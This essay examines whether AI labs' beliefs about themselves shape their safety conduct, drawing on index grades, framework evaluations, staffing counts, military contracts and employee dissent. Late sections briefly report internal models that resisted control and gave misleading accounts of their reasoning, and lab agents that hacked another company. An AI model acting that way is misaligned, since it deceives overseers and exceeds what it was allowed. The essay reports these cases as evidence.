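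Meta and DeepSeek have both called themselves open, but they got a D+ and a D− for information sharing. That grade mostly covers what companies disclose about risks and safeguards. DeepSeek publishes its models' weights and detailed technical reports, which are more useful to other engineers than to someone trying to judge the danger. Each lab seems to disclose most about what it takes pride in, as we would expect if self-conception affected conduct.

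The current harms category comes closest to measuring how models behave, because it includes safety benchmarks and a record of incidents. Anthropic led Alibaba Cloud by one letter grade in that category, but by more than two in risk assessment and information sharing. Some of Anthropic's overall lead may therefore come from describing its work in a form that outsiders can grade. The Future of Life Institute concedes that it is hard to tell poor safety practice from poor transparency.

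### Do graders favour labs that talk like them?

A lab's beliefs about itself also directly affect its grade. The indicators include whether a company's leaders publicly acknowledge catastrophic risks, and whether it has endorsed an October 2025 statement, organised by the institute, against building superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe. A company also gets credit for answering the institute's survey. A lab whose leaders talk about AI as the AI safety community does will therefore score higher, even if its engineers work exactly as other labs' engineers do. This makes it partly circular to compare the scores with labs' self-conceptions.

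Other indicators favour closed labs. One is whether companies stop users from removing a model's safeguards through further training, which is very hard once anyone can download the weights. Supporters of open models might reply that openness lets thousands of outsiders find and fix problems, but the index has no indicator for that.

The panel was harsh even on labs it might have been expected to favour. It gave Anthropic and OpenAI a D+ for existential safety, which covers preparation for AI that could match or exceed human abilities, and one reviewer called Anthropic's plan "sensible but entirely inadequate". The institute also gave reviewers a guide to Chinese regulation so that they wouldn't judge Chinese companies by the American habit of publishing voluntary commitments. But it keeps individual grades confidential, so outsiders can't check whether the panellists closest to the AI safety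 community graded Anthropic more generously than the others did.

### How much can nine companies show?

Suppose we rank the companies by how central the danger of AI is to their view of themselves, and ask how well that order matches the order of their index scores. Spearman's rank correlation, ρ, measures the match:

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² ÷ [n(n² − 1)]

Here n is the number of companies and d is the difference between a company's two ranks. The result is 1 if the two orders are identical, −1 if they are opposite and around 0 if they are unrelated.

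With so few companies, unrelated rankings often look similar by chance. Under the usual 5% test, a correlation is significant only if chance would produce one at least as strong less than one time in twenty. With eight companies, the correlation has to reach about 0.74, and with nine, about 0.70. For nine companies the formula is 1 − Σd²/120, so the squared differences in rank can total at most 36. A single company ranked six places apart on the two lists would account for all 36.

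One reasonable ranking starts with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI, in that order, because founders of each had warned about AI by the time the lab started or soon afterwards. The other five have no obvious order. The correlation is 0.90 if we put them in the order of their index scores and 0.47 if we reverse that order. Whether the result passes the test therefore depends on how we order these five labs, and we have no good way to choose.

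A pass wouldn't show that self-conception was the cause, either. If we ignore beliefs and separate the three companies with the most capable models (Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind) from the other six, the correlation is 0.82. Companies with stronger models have more dangerous abilities to test for and more outsiders demanding to see the results. The Future of Life Institute's account of the winter edition, *AI company safety practices fall short of public commitments* (2025), had already described a growing divide between these three and the rest.

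Country is another possible cause. All five companies with a published safety framework have American owners, and the four without one are Chinese or French. If five of the nine companies were picked at random, the chance of picking exactly the five with American owners would be 1 in 126. Chinese companies must file details of their algorithms with the government and carry out security assessments before release, so they may see less point in publishing voluntary rules.

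Parent companies and customers complicate the comparison too. Reviewers saw a gap between what Demis Hassabis says in public and how Google behaves in politics, but Google DeepMind can't do much about Google's political behavior. A lab that sells mainly to large businesses, as Anthropic does, will probably document its safeguards well whatever it believes, because those customers ask about them.

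The nine companies aren't fully independent cases, since Anthropic's founders came from OpenAI and several labs have adopted similar frameworks. A small sample can also hide a real effect. If the true correlation were 0.5, a study of nine companies would usually find a correlation below the 0.70 threshold, which could be misread as showing that self-conception made no difference.

Anthropic and OpenAI are the closest comparison because they are based in the same city, operate under the same laws, compete for the same researchers and share some investors. Anthropic scored 2.66 and OpenAI 2.28, a gap of about one grade step, such as from a C to a C+. With a gap this small, self-conception may matter, but not a great deal. But both labs began with people who feared AI, so their beliefs may differ too little for this comparison to be a strong test of whether self-conception matters.

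### What companies promise in their frameworks

Stelling, Murray and colleagues, who work or worked at the nonprofit SaferAI, studied one kind of evidence in much more detail. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (December 2025), they graded twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria fall into four groups: identifying risks, analysing them, reducing them, and deciding who is responsible for this work.

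Anthropic scored highest, with 34%, and the Canadian company Cohere scored lowest, with 8%. The median was 18%. Stelling and colleagues' benchmark was deliberately demanding, but they also calculated that a company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would score 54%. Even Anthropic could therefore have scored much higher by adopting its competitors' practices.

The companies had most to learn from one another about governance. The best existing practices would earn 75% in that area, while the median company got 20%. For risk analysis, the figures were 39% and 17%. Stelling and colleagues suggest that AI companies can copy governance from other industries, while good risk analysis may need methods that don't exist yet. If so, a low score on governance is better evidence of a company's choices than a low score on risk analysis. Seven of the twelve companies got nothing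 for internal audits, and only Anthropic described in detail an executive responsible for risk. This is some of the better evidence that Anthropic's self-conception affects its rules.

Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that written rules may have little to do with practice. The problem is worst for their criterion on risk culture, which scores what a company's framework says about culture rather than how its people behave. A company could score well by describing how staff should raise concerns, even if nobody there dared to, while one with excellent habits and a short document would score badly. In Schein's terms, the criterion measures artifacts and professed values but not basic assumptions. The Future of Life Institute admits that its own method may undervalue safety culture for the same reason, so neither evaluation captures the habits through which beliefs would most plausibly affect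 decisions.

Companies also have a legal reason to promise little. A California law lets the state fine a large developer up to $1 million if it violates its own framework. Stelling and colleagues found that most companies used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for major steps like pausing development. A cautious lawyer would recommend those phrases whether or not the company meant to pause.

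Anthropic ranked first in both evaluations, but this is closer to one finding than two. When the institute graded frameworks, its own panel did the scoring but used SaferAI's indicators and evidence.

### Comparing claims with products

In *Do Chatbots Walk the Talk of Responsible AI?* (October 2025), Aaronson and Moreno set out to compare what Google, OpenAI, xAI and DeepSeek claim with how their products behave. They read the companies' websites and counted words such as "safe", "fair" and "transparent" in technical reports. They then asked each company's chatbot a standard set of questions, such as how its developers had trained it to respect users' rights.

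The companies' language matched their self-conceptions fairly well. Google wrote about a broad idea of responsible AI, while OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, xAI wrote about safety. DeepSeek's American website had nothing on the subject. OpenAI's technical report used "safe" or "safety" 108 times, Google's 75 times and DeepSeek's once. More than half of the keywords in DeepSeek's report were "open". xAI had not published a technical report in time for the study. None of the four companies said on its website who was accountable for irresponsible behaviour.

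Keywords of all kinds made up 391 of about 98,000 words in the three reports, or 0.4%, though Aaronson and Moreno give the figure as 0.004%. Either percentage is weak evidence of the writers' priorities, because a report on how a model works would mostly use other words even if its writers cared deeply about fairness.

The study used the chatbots' answers as evidence of behaviour. This method fails because a chatbot can't reliably report how its developers trained it, and will produce a plausible answer regardless. DeepSeek's chatbot gave some of the most detailed examples of fair treatment, including an explanation of how housing discrimination and biased policing affect crime rates, though its developers had barely mentioned safety. Aaronson and Moreno concede that chatbots only predict likely words, but believe that the answers still reflect the companies' priorities in training. Even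 if they do, the study compares the companies' claims with their chatbots' claims, not with the companies' behaviour.

A better test would give every chatbot the same dangerous request, or the same conversation with a distressed user, and record how it responded. The study opens with a case of the second kind, that of Adam Raine, a sixteen-year-old who died by suicide in April 2025 after confiding in ChatGPT for months. OpenAI had written far more about safety than DeepSeek. One death isn't enough to rank the two companies, especially since ChatGPT has many more users, but it shows that we can learn little about a product by counting safety words.

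### Counting safety staff

The share of staff who work on safety seems to be better evidence of a lab's priorities than its statements, because salaries cost money. In *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't*, Olson (2026) roughly estimated this share for OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI. Mentat's *Safety's rounding error*, a summary of her column, reports that she counted about 373 full-time safety staff among more than 11,000 employees, or 3.4%. About 200 of them were at OpenAI and two or three at xAI.

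If those figures are right, Anthropic and Google DeepMind together had only about 170 safety staff, fewer than OpenAI alone. That is the opposite of what one would expect from their self-conceptions, but it may just be a result of how people count. At a company that considers itself a safety research lab, many people who improve the model would say they work on safety, while an outsider might count only those with "safety" or "alignment" in their job titles.

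*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* counted only full-time technical researchers and found 15 at OpenAI and 30 at Google DeepMind. The two estimates for OpenAI differ by a factor of about 13, and the two sources also differ on which lab has more. The field analysis covers an earlier year, but no reasonable rate of hiring would explain such a large gap.

The labs could settle this but have chosen not to. When the Future of Life Institute asked companies how many people worked on technical safety, only Z.ai gave a number, "10+", and that team works on immediate product safety. Anthropic and OpenAI listed teams or projects without giving their sizes. OpenAI has since made its safety staff harder to count by merging safety with research under a new vice-president in July 2026, as its head of safety was leaving (Stan, 2026, *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits*).

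Counting publications has similar problems. *How much of AI labs' research is safety* used an AI model to classify the labs' research based on titles. It warns against comparing Google DeepMind directly with the other two, because adding a paper to an index is different from featuring a post on a company's front page.

### Meta and xAI change places

In December 2025, Meta and xAI both received some of the worst possible grades for existential safety (Kulp, *It's 'kind of jarring'*, 2025). Seven months later, Meta had risen from sixth to fourth in the overall ranking, and xAI had fallen from fourth to seventh (Axios, *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*, 2026).

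Meta improved on safety as it gave up the belief in openness that had set it apart. It retreated from open weights for its most capable models, put new leaders in charge of its AI work, and published a safety report on its new Muse Spark model and a second version of its safety framework. Reviewers noticed a change in its attitude to the risks of advanced AI after the leadership change. But Meta also had commercial reasons to keep its best models to itself and legal reasons to publish a framework. It still got a D− for current harms, and reviewers criticised it for enforcing an agreement that stopped a former employee from disparaging the company.

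xAI has repeatedly been late with its safety documents. It published a draft framework in February 2025, said it would finish within three months, and missed the date. That July it released Grok 4 without any safety documentation, as *Lab Safety Culture* notes, and followed with a short report in August. By 2026 it had a framework, but reviewers found no procedure connecting its danger thresholds to decisions about release, and no evidence of a meaningful safety team. They also criticised it over reports that people had used Grok to make sexualised images of others, including minors. For the first time since the index began, xAI didn't answer the institute's survey.

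xAI and Meta are useful to compare because they are similar in so many other ways. Both are American and subject to the same laws, both have a social network and a great deal of money, and each answers to one powerful man. Musk has warned about AI for more than a decade, while Mark Zuckerberg has mostly been optimistic about it. Yet xAI scored half as much as Meta, which suggests that a leader's fear of AI is not enough to make a lab careful.

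xAI's beliefs may have affected its conduct, since people who think a truth-seeking model will be safe by nature have less reason to spend months testing it. But xAI also started years after its rivals and was in a hurry to catch up, which would explain the missing reports on its own. In either case, the founder's fear was not enough to make the lab careful. At Anthropic, the founders also hired people who shared their fear and gave some of them the job of acting on it.

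### Where the labs act alike

Labs that differ in how much they disclose and in who has authority over safety look much more alike when they sell their products. *What do frontier AI companies' job postings reveal about their plans?* (Denain and Hutcheson, 2026) found that sales and related work had become the largest category of open jobs at both Anthropic and OpenAI. Its share rose in a year from 17% to 31% at Anthropic and from 18% to 28% at OpenAI. Research made up 12% of open jobs at Anthropic and 7% at OpenAI.

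Job advertisements show whom a company wants to hire, not whom it already employs, and a single one can lead to ten hires or none. Still, it would be hard to guess from these figures which company calls itself a research organisation devoted to safety. Both companies also want far more computing power, although OpenAI was hiring people to design its own chips while Anthropic relied on outside suppliers.

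The labs have also converged on speed. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped earlier promises to pause. Leaders of the first three said in 2026 that they would support a pause, but none offered to pause first. That summer, OpenAI limited its GPT-5.6 model to selected partners at the request of the US government, which had earlier made Anthropic restrict Fable 5 (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #77*). OpenAI launched the model publicly on 9 July.

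The labs have converged on accepting military work, but they disagree about the terms. Between 2024 and 2026 Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all gave up earlier bans on military use, according to the Future of Life Institute, and xAI and Mistral were also seeking defence partnerships. In March 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI were each advertising ten jobs selling to American government customers. xAI promises to serve the military "without ideological constraints", and Mistral says customers are responsible for how they use its systems. Anthropic lost its Pentagon contract rather than drop its limits on autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance.

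Those limits still allow many uses in warfare. Reviewers criticised Anthropic over a reported link between Claude and an American strike on a school in Minab, Iran, which reportedly killed about 120 children. Dario Amodei said he didn't know how the military had used the system, but that the use "doesn't even violate our red lines", because a human had made the final decision. If Claude was involved, the limits that distinguish Anthropic from xAI would not have prevented its use.

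## Does a lab change course when its staff object?

The economist Albert Hirschman argued in 1970 that people who are unhappy with an organisation can leave, which he called exit, or speak up to try to change it, which he called voice. Tufts University's *Exit, Voice and Loyalty* explains that leaving can also bring change, because it signals that something is wrong, and that speaking up is often stressful and demanding. In a passage quoted by the Flossbach von Storch Research Institute (2023), Hirschman wrote that loyalty keeps the members who could be most influential from leaving as soon as they otherwise would, because they expect to achieve reform "from within". The political theorist Brian Barry pointed out in 1974 that people can also speak up as they leave, or stay and say nothing.

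The argument for taking part in AI development works much like loyalty to a lab. An employee who thinks every rival is more dangerous has a reason to stay even if she dislikes what her own lab is doing. But if managers know she won't leave, they have less reason to listen to her.

Objections help to separate what staff believe from what the company will act on. An employee who risks her job or gives up money to object probably means what she says. If managers then reverse a decision, the staff's belief limits what the company can do, even if the managers don't share it. If they go ahead anyway, the belief may still be part of the lab's identity, but it doesn't limit what the company does.

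### Google and the Pentagon

In 2018 Google was working on Project Maven, in which the US military used AI to analyse drone footage and help choose targets. Thousands of employees signed a petition against it, and several resigned. Nolan (2026) recounts in *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* that Google's leaders resisted at first, then decided not to renew the contract. That June Google published its AI Principles, promising not to develop AI for weapons or for surveillance that violated international norms.

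The promise had some effect. In October 2018 Google withdrew from the competition for a Pentagon cloud-computing contract worth up to $10 billion, saying it couldn't be sure the work would fit its principles. It also said it lacked some of the government certifications it needed, so it might not have won the whole contract.

Google removed the promise in February 2025. Demis Hassabis co-wrote the announcement, which argued that democracies should lead in AI. He had made a ban on military use a condition of selling DeepMind to Google. He later told staff that the principles had not changed.

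A year later the Pentagon was pressing AI companies to let it use their models for any lawful purpose. Staff at Google and OpenAI wrote an open letter, "We Will Not Be Divided", urging their leaders to join Anthropic in refusing. Engadget reported more than 450 signatures, almost 400 of them from Google. Google agreed to the Pentagon's terms in April 2026 anyway. According to Nolan, under the agreement Google's models "should not be used for" domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. But experts said the Pentagon has no enforceable duty to respect those limits. Charlie Bullock, a researcher at the legal think tank LawAI, thought Google would even have to remove technical safeguards that stopped the government from doing something lawful.

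Alex Turner, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, had spent months trying to prevent the Pentagon deal, as he describes in *I tried to stop Google DeepMind's Pentagon deal. Then I quit*. He thought Google wouldn't care if a hundred ordinary engineers resigned, but might listen to a few people it couldn't easily replace. So he and some friends collected about 250 signatures on a petition to Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, who had signed a public pledge in 2018 not to support lethal autonomous weapons. Dean then signed a legal brief supporting Anthropic against the Pentagon. Turner also wrote a 25-page proposal for contract limits and a body to review military work. Hassabis told him to have two senior policy staff evaluate it, but Turner never received their assessment. Meanwhile, senior managers assured him that Google's leaders shared his concerns and wouldn't sign such an agreement.

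Turner resigned after Google signed the agreement, and knew of only one other person who had left because of it. Dean left in August, but nothing public shows that he did so over the agreement. Turner can't know everything that Dean and Hassabis did in private, and he was angry with both. Still, if anyone inside Google won a binding limit on military use, it doesn't appear in the terms that outsiders have seen.

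Some staff then sought more power over such decisions. Members of the Communication Workers Union at Google DeepMind voted on a bid for union recognition, hoping to end the American and Israeli militaries' use of Google's AI. Fortune (2026) reported that 98% voted in favor. The figure covers only union members who voted, so it doesn't show what most of the lab's staff wanted.

### What changed after 2018?

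| | Project Maven, 2018 | Classified agreement, 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Work in dispute | Analysing drone footage | Any lawful use of Gemini |
| Staff protest | Thousands of signatures, several resignations | About 1,000 signatures by early May, at least two resignations |
| What rivals had done | Little comparable work with general-purpose AI | OpenAI and xAI had accepted similar terms |
| Likely penalty for refusing | Losing the contract | Possibly a "supply chain risk" label, as at Anthropic |
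| Result | Google let the contract lapse and made a promise about weapons | Google kept the agreement and said it "proudly" worked with the military |

Staff had less leverage by 2026. A former employee who had resigned over Maven told Nolan that layoffs had weakened workers' position, and that Google had closed many internal mailing lists and its internal social network after the earlier protest. A Google DeepMind researcher said many colleagues hadn't heard of the agreement because Google never clearly announced it. Fewer people may therefore have signed because fewer knew about the agreement, not because fewer objected.

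Refusing had also become riskier, because the government had shown with Anthropic that it might punish a company for saying no. Google could also say that its competitors had accepted the same language. Both would have made it harder for staff to win even if Google had fired nobody and kept every mailing list open.

OpenAI's experience suggests that protest can still change the terms of a contract. Staff objected to its agreement with the Pentagon, and Caitlin Kalinowski, a senior member of its robotics team, said she had resigned on "principle" (Michigan Public's *OpenAI robotics leader resigns over concerns about Pentagon AI deal* (2026)). Altman apologised for the deal, calling it "sloppy and opportunistic", and said OpenAI would renegotiate parts of it. But customers were boycotting ChatGPT at the same time, so staff were not the only source of pressure. Google's agreement came later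 and attracted less attention outside the company. Staff seem to have more influence when customers are angry too, though two cases are too few to establish that.

The 2018 protest had a lasting effect outside Google. The New York Times reported in March 2026 that some Pentagon officials were reluctant to rely on the company because it had backed out before. Google also stopped bidding for a military drone contract in 2026, apparently after an internal ethics review. Staff objections to weapons may therefore still have some influence, but not enough to make Google give up an agreement that covers most of what the military might want to do.

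The DeepMind researcher told Nolan that colleagues felt "a pride in doing AI for good". That pride was strong enough that people protested and resigned, but it no longer limited what Google could sell. The weapons promise seems to have depended heavily on the staff's power to enforce it.

### The right to warn

In May 2024, days after Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever left OpenAI, Vox reported that the company had been asking departing employees to sign an agreement never to criticise it. Those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had worked on AI governance, refused to sign, though he believed it would cost him about 85% of his family's wealth.

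Altman said he was embarrassed, that he hadn't known about the threat to people's shares, and that OpenAI had never taken any back. Vox then published company documents, signed by Altman, that gave OpenAI the power to do so. He may not have read them closely, but they make it harder to treat the threat as a mistake by someone junior. Within a week OpenAI released most former employees from the agreement. It also told former employees that it wouldn't cancel their shares, and Kokotajlo kept his.

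The objectors won quickly and completely, unlike the Google staff who objected to military work. But OpenAI only had to give up a way of silencing people, which had become an embarrassment and would have put off recruits. It didn't have to delay a model or turn down a customer. Other labs had similar terms. That summer an Anthropic co-founder acknowledged that the company had used non-disparagement clauses in some severance agreements, and wrote that it was removing them because they conflicted with its mission.

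On 4 June 2024 thirteen current and former lab employees published an open letter called "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". Eleven were from OpenAI and two from Google DeepMind, and six signed anonymously. William Saunders, who proposed rules for people caught up in the AI race, signed by name. The signatories argued that ordinary whistleblower laws protect people who report crimes, but many of the risks that worried them weren't yet illegal.

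They asked the companies to stop using agreements that forbid criticism over risks, to support a culture of open criticism, and to give staff an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and independent experts. They also asked companies not to punish anyone who published confidential information about risks after other channels had failed. Companies were least likely to accept this request, because it would let employees judge when the other channels had failed.

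OpenAI replied that it agreed debate was crucial and that it already had an anonymous hotline. It later published its whistleblowing policy, and when the Future of Life Institute compared seven companies in summer 2025, only OpenAI had done so. The letter and the dispute over shares came so close together that it is hard to separate their effects. Together they made it safer for OpenAI's staff to object, but they gave nobody the power to stop a release. Not every company followed, and the institute was still criticising Meta two years later for enforcing an agreement of this kind.

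### Leaving Anthropic, and staying

Mrinank Sharma resigned from Anthropic in February 2026. He had worked there since 2023 and led its Safeguards Research Team, where his work included defences against AI-assisted bioterrorism, according to Landymore's *Anthropic Researcher Quits in Cryptic Public Letter*. In a public letter, he warned that the world was in peril and wrote that he had repeatedly seen, in himself and at the company, how hard it was to let values govern actions. But he didn't identify a decision that he wanted Anthropic to reverse.

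Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September after three years of research on training AI models, most of it at OpenAI and the last four months at Anthropic. He wrote that OpenAI's staff "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes", while Anthropic's staff understood the risks but were "locked in a race to get there first" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*). He thought the argument for taking part in the race had trapped the people who believed it.

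Coxon left Anthropic two months before any of his shares in the company would have vested, according to Axios' *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* (2026). Some critics say that warnings like his advertise a powerful product, but he had little to gain from advertising Anthropic's. He still owned shares in OpenAI, but he had accused OpenAI of irresponsibility too.

He told Axios, however, that he hadn't seen Anthropic compromise on safety to stay ahead of its competitors. He feared that it would have to if the race continued, and he thought its staff were sometimes too paranoid about OpenAI and China, which made it easier to justify pressing on. This forecast is less damaging to Anthropic than a report of a skipped test would have been, but it is harder to answer, because Anthropic could follow every current rule and he could still be right.

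Two senior colleagues publicly agreed with much of what he had written. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade at more than 10%. He thought the company was trying its best, but wrote that it did "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence", meaning a way to ensure that AI far more capable than humans reliably does what humans intend. Samuel Marks added that employees tended to be more concerned the more senior they were (Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026)).

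Both of them stayed. As The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* points out, Coxon and Hubinger disagreed less about the danger than about whether the race was a good enough reason to keep working. Hubinger's statement shows that senior staff at Anthropic feel able to admit in public that the company hasn't solved its central problem, which few employers would welcome. But a company can allow a lot of criticism without changing its plans, and might even find it easier to keep worried staff if they can say what they think.

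Huamani (2026) reports in *‘Gambling with our lives’* that Anthropic didn't immediately respond to a request for comment on Coxon's resignation, but had recently said it was acting to "prioritize safety over speed when the two are in tension". Anthropic made that statement before Coxon left, so his resignation can't have prompted it.

Coxon's announcement reached more than 100 million views, compared with 6.1 million for Leike's in 2024 and about a million for Sharma's. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, suggests that Coxon's timing was better because the public had since turned against data centres. He also warns that people can come to believe something because they keep hearing it, whether or not it is true. The view count is evidence of the public's mood, but almost no evidence of how many of Coxon's colleagues agreed with him.

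"Pacing the Frontier", a statement that more than 1,200 lab employees had signed by late July, might be a better guide to staff opinion. The signatories asked the US government to help build tools for slowing AI down if that became necessary. But they included Dario Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (Fortune, 2026), so this wasn't a case of staff objecting to their leaders. Signing also didn't commit anyone to slow down, and on 28 August OpenAI began training a model that it described as significantly more powerful than its best public one.

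### Models that staff don't want to release

By November the disagreement extended to the labs' most valuable products. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, drew on more than two dozen sources familiar with debates at the two companies. They said that many employees no longer believed the strongest internal models could be safely released. In tests, the models had been difficult or impossible to control, and some had produced misleading accounts of their own reasoning. Some insiders thought researchers could fix this, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. Several employees said executives did not grasp how serious the risks had become.

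OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", that its responsibility began in training, and that it might hold back even at a cost. It also said it had delayed the early training of a recent model for more security work.

Anthropic's delay is the more informative part of these replies, because it had already happened and presumably involved some sacrifice. But Anthropic's reply didn't name the model or say how long the delay lasted, and outsiders can't tell whether staff had demanded it. Earlier in the year, *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (Axios, 2026) cited a source as saying that the labs had changed how they thought about safety after OpenAI's agents hacked another company. Managers might have become more careful after that even if no employee had complained.

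"Many" is also imprecise. Two dozen well-placed people can know a lot about a debate without knowing what thousands of their colleagues think, and alarmed people have more reason to talk to a reporter.

A lab might keep a model internal for profit, so doing so wouldn't prove that its worried staff had prevailed. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Field, Douglas and Krueger invited 182 people and interviewed 25 in August and September 2025: seven current and four former researchers at frontier labs, nine academics, three people from other companies and two from nonprofits. Of the 20 who gave a clear answer, half expected labs to reserve models capable of AI research for internal use, a fifth expected public release, and the rest thought it would depend on the circumstances. The abstract reports a higher figure, with 17 of the 25 expecting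 companies or governments to increasingly keep such systems internal.

The most common reason the researchers gave for secrecy was competitive advantage, which came up in 12 interviews. The shortage of computing power came up in ten, and security or the danger of spreading the technology in only six. If these researchers are right, a lab that keeps its best model to itself is usually acting as a profit-seeking company would. The sample is small and not random, and an AI model, Claude, sorted the answers into categories, so the exact proportions don't mean much.

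The interviews also suggest that lab staff are free to talk about the dangers of AI. Every interviewee currently at a frontier lab reported regular discussions there about AI improving itself, and one said that leaders raised these worries unprompted and encouraged staff to think about them. But discussing a risk is much easier than telling a manager not to train the next model, and the interviewees weren't asked whether anyone had tried that.

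Staff views would matter more if a lab kept a model for internal use. Customers can't boycott a product they have never seen, and reporters would struggle to investigate it, so employees might be the only people outside management who could object in time. But such models could also make employees easier to replace. A professor told Field and colleagues that companies with self-improving AI won't need so many researchers, and that "you become irrelevant". Resigning, which Hirschman called exit, would then put much less pressure on a lab, because a threat to resign works only if the employer needs the person making it.

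### Can responsible people make up an irresponsible company?

*Irresponsible Companies Can Be Made of Responsible Employees* argues that a lab could risk the end of the world even if nearly all its employees would prefer that it didn't. The argument starts from the fact that a company can't lose more than everything it has, so from a purely financial point of view, the end of the world is no worse than bankruptcy.

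Suppose, using invented numbers, that a lab worth $1 trillion can either race ahead, with a 5% chance of destroying the world, or go slowly, with a 10% chance of going bankrupt. Its expected value is $950 billion if it races and $900 billion if it goes slowly, so it will race if it considers only its own money. But nearly all its employees would rather lose their jobs than their lives, so they would choose to go slowly.

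The company could still get them to race in several ways. It could hire people who think the risk is small, or who don't like to speak up. It could give information about the danger only to a separate team, and underfund that team until its members leave. Or it could rely on each objector being weak alone. If fifty key researchers resigned together, they might stop the project, but anyone who goes first loses her shares and gets replaced. Turner worried about this at Google, where he thought managers could break up a group by offering a few of its members large bonuses to stay. Nobody has to plan any of this, because companies that happen to work this way may outcompete the others.

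An OpenAI employee who discussed the essay online gave a more ordinary explanation, which was that most people treat their job as a job and don't have strong beliefs about where their work is leading. He said OpenAI had roughly doubled in size every year, so it couldn't have kept everyone in agreement even if it had tried. He knew of only one person whom OpenAI had arguably fired for acting on fears of extinction, and the circumstances were complicated. Most of the worried people who left had felt unhappy or sidelined. His account answers the suspicion of a purge, but it should still concern anyone relying on staff to restrain the company, because people who feel sidelined and leave can't object from within.

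Others replied that employees may not need persuading, because many accept the argument for taking part and think the gamble is the safer choice. That describes Anthropic better than the idea that it overrules its staff.

The essay presents its mechanisms as possibilities, not as a full account of how labs work, and some of them are very hard to test. If a study found no sign that a lab screened out worried applicants, a critic could say that the lab did so indirectly, by judging "culture fit". There are also some counterexamples in the labs' history. Google's staff managed to act together in 2018, and so did nearly all of OpenAI's in their 2023 revolt, though that revolt also protected the value of their shares. Acting together against a launch that was about to make them rich would be a much harder test.

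### The objections that outsiders don't hear about

Outsiders know about dissent at the labs almost entirely from cases where it failed. An employee who persuades her manager to delay a model has no reason to resign and probably no permission to talk about it. Mira Murati made sure an OpenAI model went through a safety review, but this became public only because Musk sued the company.

Resignations are therefore a poor measure of how well a lab listens to its staff. In the following invented example, one in ten people whose objections fail resigns publicly.

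| | Serious objections in a year | Objections that managers accept | Public resignations |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lab that rarely listens | 100 | 10 | 9 |
| Lab that often listens | 100 | 70 | 3 |
| Lab that often listens, with staff who object more freely | 400 | 280 | 12 |

The third lab accepts 280 objections a year, but its staff raise so many that the unsuccessful ones still lead to more resignations than at any other lab. A newspaper reader would see only the last column and conclude that this lab was the worst. Anthropic could be in this position, since it has hired so many people who worry about AI. It could equally be a lab where people argue constantly and seldom change anything, and we couldn't tell which from the number of resignations.

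People who speak out when they leave are also unusual. Someone who had worked at Anthropic for five years would know far more than Coxon did about what happens when staff object, but would also have much more to lose by speaking.
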